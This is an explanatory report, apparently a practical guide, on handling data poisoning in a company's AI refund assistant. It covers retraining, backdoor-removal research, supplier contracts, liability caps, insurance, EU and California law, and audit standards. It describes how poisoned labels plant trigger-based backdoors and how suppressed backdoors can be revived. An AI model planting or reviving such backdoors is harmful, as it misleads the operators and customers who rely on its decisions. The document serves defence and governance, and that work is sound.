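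Whether the company must notify an authority depends on the country, the industry and what the model did. For US hospitals, the Health Sector Coordinating Council lists the Food and Drug Administration for incidents involving medical devices, the federal Office for Civil Rights for breaches of patient information, and state agencies. A refund model that leaked nothing may not trigger any such duty, but a lawyer should check early because deadlines can be short.

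### Returning to an earlier model

The quickest repair is to go back to a version that was not trained on the suspect data. The company has two such versions, the assistant it used until January and the one it trained for comparison. It should choose according to the data each was trained on, not the date of the first bad refund, because an attacker may wait months before using a backdoor.

An old model may no longer suit the job. It may predate a refund limit introduced in January, for example, or have a fault that a later update corrected. The Health Sector Coordinating Council therefore recommends a shortened round of testing in the current environment before an earlier version returns to service.

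### Retraining without the source

Retraining means going back to the base model, the general model the company started with, and fine-tuning it again without the suspect data. Researchers usually treat this as the standard that other repairs should match, but it works only if the company removes all the poisoned data.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training data for image classifiers, then retrained them without the manipulated examples that a hypothetical defender had found. The harm remained even when the defender had found 80% of those examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, likewise warn that poison left in the data makes the trigger work again in the new model.

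The same could easily happen with the conversations. If contractor 23 planted 90 poisoned conversations and the company removed only 72 (80%), the other 18 would stay in the training data. In one earlier experiment on a language model, 20 poisoned examples were enough to poison the model at a high learning rate.

The company should therefore remove data by source instead of record by record. If contractor 23 acted alone, the company can drop that person's 1,250 conversations and keep the other 48,750. If an intruder used an administrator's account, or contractors shared logins, the company can no longer use contractor numbers to tell who did what, and it should drop all 50,000. Since this model handles money, the company should also drop them all if it can't work out what happened.

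### Further training on clean data

A company that can't afford to retrain its model from scratch may hope that further training on clean data will remove the backdoor. Experiments have had mixed results. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), later fine-tuning on harmless data did remove backdoors, even though that data never contained the trigger. The paper contrasts this with a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived safety training. It suggests that the results differ because its backdoors were unlike anything in the later training data and because it used a stricter measure of whether an attack had succeeded. A stricter measure may also make a weakened backdoor appear to have been removed.

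Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They worked with six models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. The backdoors still worked after a short run of further training on about 84 million tokens of clean web text. A longer run might have done more, but a company that doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to stop.

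Bouger and colleagues then trained each model to ignore one known trigger and found that some of its other backdoors weakened too. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched its output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

A defender could use this effect against an unknown backdoor by planting a known, harmless one and then removing it. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested the idea in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), running 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model that they had trained to use tools. Planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. Training the model to behave normally when it saw the second trigger then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained.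 In 35 of 40 detailed runs, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time by the end.

These are the most encouraging results for a company that doesn't know the trigger, although five runs in 40 is a high failure rate for a model that issues refunds. After the planting step, the original trigger sometimes set off the new behaviour, so the defender must choose a harmless behaviour to plant. Models with several backdoors were harder to clean, and traces of the original trigger remained in a repaired model's internal calculations. Huang and colleagues planted all their backdoors through fine-tuning, so the method may work less well on poison from pretraining.

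### Machine unlearning and editing

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. None consistently matched retraining, even with a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training.

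The results depended on what the poison did. In one test, the poison had cut an image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Continued training on the clean data raised that to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. The same method usually failed when the poison targeted particular images, and two other methods reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model further than ordinary examples do, in a direction that clean data doesn't correct.

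Their language model, GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, was tiny by current standards, so the figures may not apply to larger models. *MUBox* (2025), which tested image models, also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack.

One method, selective synaptic dampening, weakens the parts of a model that respond most to the known bad examples. Goel and colleagues found that it could remove a simple backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of the poison. But it also reduced the model's general accuracy, and it failed completely when the attacker swapped labels between two classes. Schoepf and Foster's improved version cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

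The company knows that "Oxmoor Parcels" is the trigger, so it could also edit the model directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a backdoor can correspond to a single direction in a model's internal calculations. Removing that direction outright also made models worse at refusing harmful requests, so the paper's method, NEEDLE, makes a series of smaller edits that preserve refusals.

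A model edited to remove a backdoor may pass every test and still have it. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes an edit that reduced the trigger's success rate to 0%. After one training pass over five poisoned examples, the attack worked 100% of the time on the edited model, but still 0% of the time on a model that had never had the backdoor. In the same tests, a version of NEEDLE left the attack working 58.3% of the time even before the extra training. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) had already warned that attackers could revive suppressed backdoors, in one case just by querying the model.

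This is a practical danger for the refund assistant because it keeps learning from customer ratings, which could supply a few more poisoned examples. After several years of government-funded research, Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem and say defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

If a model spends money, runs commands or keeps learning from outsiders, the company should either restore a clean earlier version or retrain it. Other repairs are reasonable for a drafting tool whose text employees check, or as a stopgap during retraining.

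### When the base model is the problem

Retraining won't help if the backdoor was already in the base model. The company can test for this by asking the original base model about Oxmoor Parcels. If it shows the same bias, fine-tuning it again would probably carry the backdoor into the new assistant. A normal answer is less informative, because the base model may not have learned how to handle refunds.

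Only the base model's developer has the data and computers to retrain it. The company can report the problem and wait, or switch to another developer's model and repeat its own fine-tuning and tests. It probably can't inspect the new developer's training data either.

### What the company has to prove

To recover money from Tarnbrook for breach of contract, the company generally has to prove four things. In most common-law courts, it must show that each is more likely than not to be true.

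| What to prove | Records that help | Tarnbrook's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The data was poisoned | Relabelled samples, contractor numbers, models trained with and without contractor 23's work | These were honest mistakes |
| It was poisoned on delivery | Signed files and hash list, signed receipt, untouched original | Someone at the company changed it |
| Tarnbrook broke a promise | Contract schedules, change log, screening and relabelling records | It did every check it promised |
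| The loss followed | Training record with hashes, refund logs, invoices, timesheets | The company was going to retrain anyway |

The second point is fairly easy if the files used in training match the hashes that Tarnbrook signed.

To test whether contractor 23's conversations caused the bias towards Oxmoor Parcels, the company can retrain the assistant several times with them and several times without them. If the bias appears only when the conversations are included, they caused it. Proving that the contractor acted deliberately is harder, but 90 errors that all favour one courier are difficult to explain as carelessness.

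The third point could defeat the claim. If Tarnbrook knew nothing of the poison and did every check properly, it broke neither of its limited warranties. The company would then look for another broken promise, such as contractor 23 letting a relative do the work or the agency skipping an identity check. The clause that makes Tarnbrook responsible for its subcontractors' work may also help, though the two sides would probably disagree about how far it reaches. If neither worked, the company would have to rely on the no-fault refund, if it negotiated one.

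On the fourth point, courts often refuse to compensate losses that the buyer could reasonably have avoided. If the assistant kept issuing refunds on its own for three weeks after the warning, Tarnbrook would argue that it shouldn't pay for losses from those weeks. If the company had already planned to retrain in June, it may recover only the extra cost of retraining in March instead.

### No known court cases

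A search of news reports found no lawsuit or settlement over deliberately poisoned training data. The search did not cover court records or insurance disputes, and companies often settle privately, so cases may exist.

The best-known disputes over training data are about copyright. Mondaq's *AI Litigation Roundup* calls copyright the largest category of US AI litigation and describes a $1.5 billion settlement between the AI developer Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate collections. In October 2026, the publisher of *USA Today* sued OpenAI for more than $250 million and asked the court to order the destruction of models and training sets containing its journalism, according to The Legal 500's *AI Training Data, Copyright Risk And Commercial Liability* (2026). In a poisoning claim, the developer would be suing its supplier rather than being sued by copyright owners,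 and the copyright rulings offer little guidance on how to prove that a backdoor came from a particular file.

The contract can fill some of this gap. It could name an independent examiner to decide whether data was poisoned, and describe the retraining experiment that both parties will accept as evidence.

### Caps, indemnities and indirect losses

Suppose the company proves its whole claim of $900,000: $250,000 for investigation, $350,000 for replacement data and retraining, and $300,000 for testing the new model before release. The contract's liability cap limits what Tarnbrook can owe the company to the $200,000 fee, so the company bears the other $700,000. If the contract counts a refund of the fee towards the cap, the refund uses up the whole $200,000.

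An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's specified losses. It can make recovery easier, because the parties may agree that Tarnbrook will pay for tampering even if it did nothing wrong. But an indemnity doesn't raise the cap unless the contract provides for that.

| Term in the contract | What Tarnbrook owes | What the company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Cap equal to the fee | $200,000 | $700,000 |
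| Cap of three times the fee | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Indemnity for repair costs, under the fee cap | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Indemnity for repair costs, with its own $1 million limit | $900,000 | Nothing |
| The same indemnity, but Tarnbrook has only $150,000 | $900,000, of which it pays $150,000 | $750,000 |

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample contract would be little help in recovering the $900,000, because its indemnity covers claims by third parties, such as a customer who sues the company, and not the company's own losses. Its cap on liability doesn't apply to breaches of data security, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An intruder changing labels would probably count as a breach of data security. It is less clear whether a contractor misusing legitimate access would, or whether the contractor's misconduct would count as Tarnbrook's.

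Many contracts also exclude indirect or consequential losses. Courts in different countries define these losses differently, but lost profits are often disputed. Tarnbrook might argue that the $300,000 of testing was indirect, which would reduce even an uncapped claim to $600,000. Penningtons Manches Cooper advises businesses to allocate liability explicitly, and a clause can list the repair costs by name.

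> If Tampering occurred before delivery, the Supplier shall reimburse the Buyer's reasonable costs of investigating it, replacing the Data, and retraining and retesting every model trained on the Data, whether or not the Supplier was at fault. These are direct losses. They are subject to a separate limit of $1,000,000 and to no other limit or exclusion.

Tarnbrook may well refuse to risk $1 million on a $200,000 sale. It could ask for a higher price, but without a reliable estimate of the risk, neither side can tell how much more would be fair. A cap of two or three times the fee is a more likely compromise.

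A small supplier may be unable to pay what it has agreed to. Tarnbrook has two owners, who probably aren't personally liable for its debts, and its main assets may be some computers and unpaid invoices. If contractor 23 also worked on data for other customers, those customers will all claim at once. The company can reduce its exposure by keeping a clean version of the assistant ready, which would lower the repair bill even if Tarnbrook can't pay.

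### Insurance

The contract can require Tarnbrook to carry professional liability insurance, which covers claims that its work was faulty, and to show the policy before delivery. The limit often applies to the total of all claims in a year. If four customers each claimed $900,000 under a policy with a $1 million limit, an equal split would give each of them $250,000. These policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the insured, so the company should ask whether Tarnbrook would still be covered if the dishonest person was an agency worker.

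The company's own cyber insurance might cover some of the rest, but the insurer may have written the policy with break-ins and stolen data in mind. Before buying a policy, the company should ask the insurer in writing whether it covers data altered by someone with permission to edit it, and whether it covers the cost of retraining a model or only of restoring files from a backup. The company should also check for exclusions that mention AI.

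If the policy did cover the remaining $700,000, with a limit of $500,000 and the company paying the first $50,000, the insurer would pay $500,000 and the company would bear the other $200,000. The insurer could then try to recover its payment from Tarnbrook, using the company's records to prove the same four points.

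## What laws and audit standards require

As of October 2026, few binding requirements deal with poisoning. The training-data laws already in force mostly require developers to publish a description of their data. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to defend some systems against data poisoning, but it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Certification standards go into more detail, and companies adopt them by choice or because a customer insists. Government guidance, such as the documents from the NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate, is not binding.

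### The EU AI Act on data, attacks and suppliers

The AI Act's strictest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and the safety components of some regulated products. The refund assistant is probably not high-risk, because issuing refunds isn't a listed use. But under *Article 25* of the Act, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. If the company turned its assistant into a tool for screening job applicants, all the duties below would apply.

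The European Commission's official text, *Article 10*, requires suitable practices for the data's origin and collection, and for labelling, cleaning and updating it. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The article covers training, validation and test data, but it doesn't mention poisoning. Checking labels helps with both accidental errors and poisoning, because a wrong label is an error whoever made it. But the specific faults that providers must look for are biases and gaps, so a provider could examine its data thoroughly for both and never look for a backdoor.

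Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning (attacks that try to manipulate the training data) and tampering with pre-trained components, such as a base model. It does not set a detection rate or prescribe a method, so the provider must judge what is appropriate and defend that judgement in its technical documentation, which it must write before the system goes on sale.

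The wording fits outsiders better than insiders, because the paragraph begins with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and a labelling contractor has permission to edit the data. The later sentence on poisoning doesn't repeat that limit, so a cautious provider should assume it covers dishonest contractors too.

Providers often can't tell whether a bad record comes from an attack or an accident. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning research on robustness covers unwanted changes in a model's output from both causes, including changes due to faults in training data. The Act covers errors and faults in Article 15(4) and attacks in Article 15(5). Relabelling a random sample of records would help a provider address both accidental faults and attacks.

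A high-risk system can also meet Article 15's security requirements by satisfying the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements. This counts only for the requirements that the system's declaration of conformity covers. If the declaration covers only ordinary software flaws, the provider still has to deal with poisoning.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains two further articles that affect record-keeping. Article 17 requires written procedures for acquiring, labelling, storing and filtering data, in proportion to the provider's size. Article 18 requires providers to keep their technical and quality-management documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under the example contract, Tarnbrook must keep its collection and labelling records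 for only seven years. Article 18 doesn't list a supplier's own records, but a provider that relies on them to support its documents should ask the supplier to keep them for ten years or keep copies itself.

#### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that these rules cover companies that supply inputs to high-risk systems as well as those that operate the systems.

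The article lists AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes, but not datasets. Labelling is plainly a service. A finished dataset might count as a component, although a supplier could dispute that. The provider needs the information for Article 10 either way, so it should get a written agreement with every data supplier instead of waiting for a court to decide whether datasets are covered.

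Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they offer is a general-purpose AI model. The volunteers who maintain a free dataset therefore don't have to sign anything. But a provider that trains a high-risk system on free data must still meet Articles 10 and 15, even though the supplier doesn't have to help.

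The Act leaves warranties, refunds and liability to the parties. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Until it does, Tarnbrook's schedule of sources, incident notices and audit rights would be a sensible starting point.

### What applies now

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

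| Duty | Who has it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 10, 15 and 25(4), listed uses | Providers of systems for recruitment and other listed purposes | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, regulated products | Providers of AI safety components that need outside assessment | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model rules | Developers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
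| California's disclosure law | Developers of generative AI for the public | In force since 1 January 2026, with an appeal pending |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing changes. It is debatable whether retraining on a new dataset changes a system's design, so a provider shouldn't rely on the exemption without legal advice.

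The European Union also allowed the Commission to limit Articles 10, 15 and 25 for some regulated products whose own legislation protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. Under the same amendments, breaches of Article 25's supplier-agreement rule can now lead to a fine.

### Laws that require disclosure

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, as the law firm CMS (2026) notes. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The French consultancy inno3 points out that this duty applies even to developers who release their models under open-source licences. It also notes that the Act's definition of open source guarantees access to a model's code, parameters and architecture, but not to its training data. Article 55 adds security duties for developers of models that the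 Act classes as a systemic risk.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training datasets. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it covers systems released since January 2022 and lists 12 categories of information. The required information includes the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether collection is continuing, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026).

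Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that California's AI training-data transparency law, AB 2013, is unconstitutional. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, finding that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting greater transparency. CAIDP, a policy group that also backs the law, expects a ruling later in 2026 and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

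These disclosures help a company fill in the "unknown" line in its inventory for a purchased base model. If researchers report that someone has poisoned a public dataset, the company can check whether the model's developer named it as a source. But a high-level summary needn't include snapshot dates or hashes, so the company would still have to ask the developer which version it used. Neither law requires the summary to show that the developer looked for poison. Naming sources may also help attackers choose where to plant poison, though many attackers could guess the most popular sources.

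A company that fine-tunes a chatbot for public use should also check whether it counts as a developer under California law. If so, it would have to describe purchased data such as Tarnbrook's, so any confidentiality clause in the supplier's contract should allow that.

### Comparing the standards

HITRUST's certification for AI systems has up to 44 requirements, about a quarter of which concern training data or its suppliers. Besides the catalogue and supplier agreements, the certification requires an organisation to review its AI providers, verify the origin and integrity of AI assets, and record which datasets and settings produced each model. HITRUST compared 21 other publications when it drafted the requirements, but didn't try to include every measure from those publications.

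The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how to audit the AI Controls Matrix, a list of security controls from an industry group. The guidelines cover organisations that train or fine-tune models. Auditors should read the licences for training datasets and the contracts with data providers. They should also check that security testing includes attacks such as poisoning, and that the organisation deals with what the tests find.

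ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI that companies can be certified against. Its controls cover the acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation of data, and relationships with suppliers. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the decision, so a customer should ask which ones it left out.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, asks developers who train on public data to record where and when they obtained it, so that they can check later whether a reported attack affected them. ETSI, a European standards body, has since developed the code into a European standard, EN 304 223.

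| Standard | Main demands for outside data | What it leaves to the company or auditor |
|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | Catalogue, inventory, checks for malicious patterns, supplier reviews and agreements | What makes a source trusted, and how much poison the checks must catch |
| AI Controls Matrix | Dataset licences, provider contracts, security tests that include poisoning | The size of the audit sample and the pass mark for the tests |
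| ISO/IEC 42001 | Processes for data quality, provenance and suppliers | Which controls apply, and how strict they are |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Records of public data's source and date, supply chain security | How to find poison in the recorded data |

HITRUST has the most specific checklist for a company that trains on purchased data. A company that uses a lot of web data should also adopt the UK record-keeping rule, since a crawl has no supplier to review. Because the standards overlap, the same inventory, contracts and test records can serve as evidence for several of them.

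### How an auditor tests a control

Take the rule that no dataset may enter training before two people approve it. An auditor would examine it in five ways.

| Part of the test | What the auditor looks at | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The written rule, who approved it and when they last reviewed it | The rule covers purchased data but not downloads |
| Procedure | The steps staff follow, and whether engineers describe them in the same way | Only the security team knows about the second approver |
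| Evidence | A sample of files from real training runs | A file has no approval record |
| Measurement | Figures such as the share of runs that used an exception | The company doesn't count exceptions |
| Handling of failures | A past failure and what the company did about it | Staff closed the case without retesting the model |

An auditor who samples files from the catalogue will miss any unapproved ones, because they aren't listed there. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to get a full inventory of the models developed or changed during the audit period and compare it with the logs of training runs. Auditors can use the same logs to check datasets, by sampling files from them and tracing each one back to its approval.

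The guidelines also require auditors to verify that the company retested a repaired model. Retesting is particularly important for poisoning because several methods of removing backdoors only appear to work.

HITRUST sets out its scoring rules in a separate assessment handbook. A customer reading any scored report should ask for the results on individual data requirements, since an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose an auditor gave the five parts equal weight, and a company scored 100% on four of them but 80% on the fifth because one in five sampled files lacked the right evidence. The company's overall score would still be 96%.

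### Tracing ten files

Suppose an auditor visits the example company in February 2027, a month before anyone notices the suspicious refunds for Oxmoor Parcels. Over the past year, the company has trained models on 400 files from outside suppliers. The auditor picks ten of these files at random from the training logs and checks whether each has a catalogue entry with a matching hash, a signed contract and test records.

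| Files | Contents | Catalogue entry | Contract | Test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tarnbrook's conversations | Hashes match | Licence DL-0417 | Complete |
| 4 | Product descriptions | Hashes match | Signed | Complete |
| 2 | Call transcripts | Hashes match | Signed | Complete |
| 2 | Translated customer questions | Hashes match | None found | Complete |

The purchasing department may have misfiled the two missing contracts, which somebody could fix in an hour. Their absence doesn't suggest that anyone poisoned the translations. But if nobody signed the contracts, the company has no warranties from the translation agency, no right to inspect its work and perhaps no licence to use the data. The agency would also have no contractual duty to report a dishonest translator. The company should suspend both entries, find out which models were trained on the files, and either get a contract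 signed or stop using the data.

The approvals are more worrying, because the two people who approved each entry without a contract may have done the same for other data. The auditor should check everything they approved, and every other file from the agency.

Ten files are too few to show how widespread the problem is. Two failures in ten are consistent with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%, at 95% confidence. If both failed files came from the same order, the problem might be confined to that order.

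A perfect result would also have been weak evidence. Even if a fifth of all the files lacked contracts, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 11% of the time. The auditor would need to check 59 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty file when 5% are faulty.

Without the contracts, the company would probably break HITRUST's rule on agreements with commercial data providers. If the system is high-risk, the company could also be fined under the AI Act after December 2027.

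Tarnbrook's two files pass every check, even if one contains contractor 23's 90 poisoned conversations. The auditor has correctly confirmed that the company followed its process, but the assistant is still approving refunds it shouldn't.

### What certification is worth

A certificate shows that an auditor found certain controls in place for a particular system at a particular time. HITRUST's AI certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the general security assessment that accompanies it. As with a data supplier's certificates, customers should check the date and scope, and ask which requirements the company inherited from somebody else. HITRUST estimates that health companies may be able to inherit 85% of the requirements in a HITRUST assessment from a certified cloud provider, which may know nothing about who labelled the data.

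HITRUST argues that the industry has plenty of AI standards but lacks reliable ways to show organisations follow them. Audits help with this by making every supplier or developer meet the same minimum, and a small customer can rely on an auditor's work instead of sending its own questionnaire. Audits also force companies to produce the hashes, contracts and training records they will need if something goes wrong. In March 2027, the example company can trace the bad conversations to one contractor only because it has those records.

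HITRUST also cites certified organisations that reported no breach over a two-year period. This is some evidence about ordinary intrusions, although organisations that seek certification may already have better security. It is very weak evidence about poisoning, because victims may never notice it. HITRUST describes its aim as managing risk, not achieving absolute security, and expects insurance to cover some of the remaining risk.

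In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley argues that AI safety audits examine what models produce and neglect the data used to train them. He adds that no UK standard or certification defines a trusted training dataset, and that no single public body is responsible for addressing the problem. Sackley has an interest in the outcome, because he works in public policy at the University of Southampton and recommends the university's own researchers for the job.

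His complaint about audits is too broad if it includes security audits, since HITRUST and the Cloud Security Alliance both require auditors to examine training data. He is right that a definition is missing, and the gap extends beyond Britain, since neither HITRUST nor the AI Act provides one.

A standard could define a trusted dataset by what people can verify about it, such as a fixed version, a known author for every record and an independent check of a random sample. A definition that required the data to be free of poison would be impossible to apply, because no test can establish that. The standard would also need different levels for different uses, as in the company's own risk ranking.

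Auditors could also plant made-up bad records to test whether the controls catch them, as a company can do to test its own reviewers. Customers could then compare companies' results. If an auditor planted 50 records at each of two companies with the same certificate, one might find 45 and the other only five.
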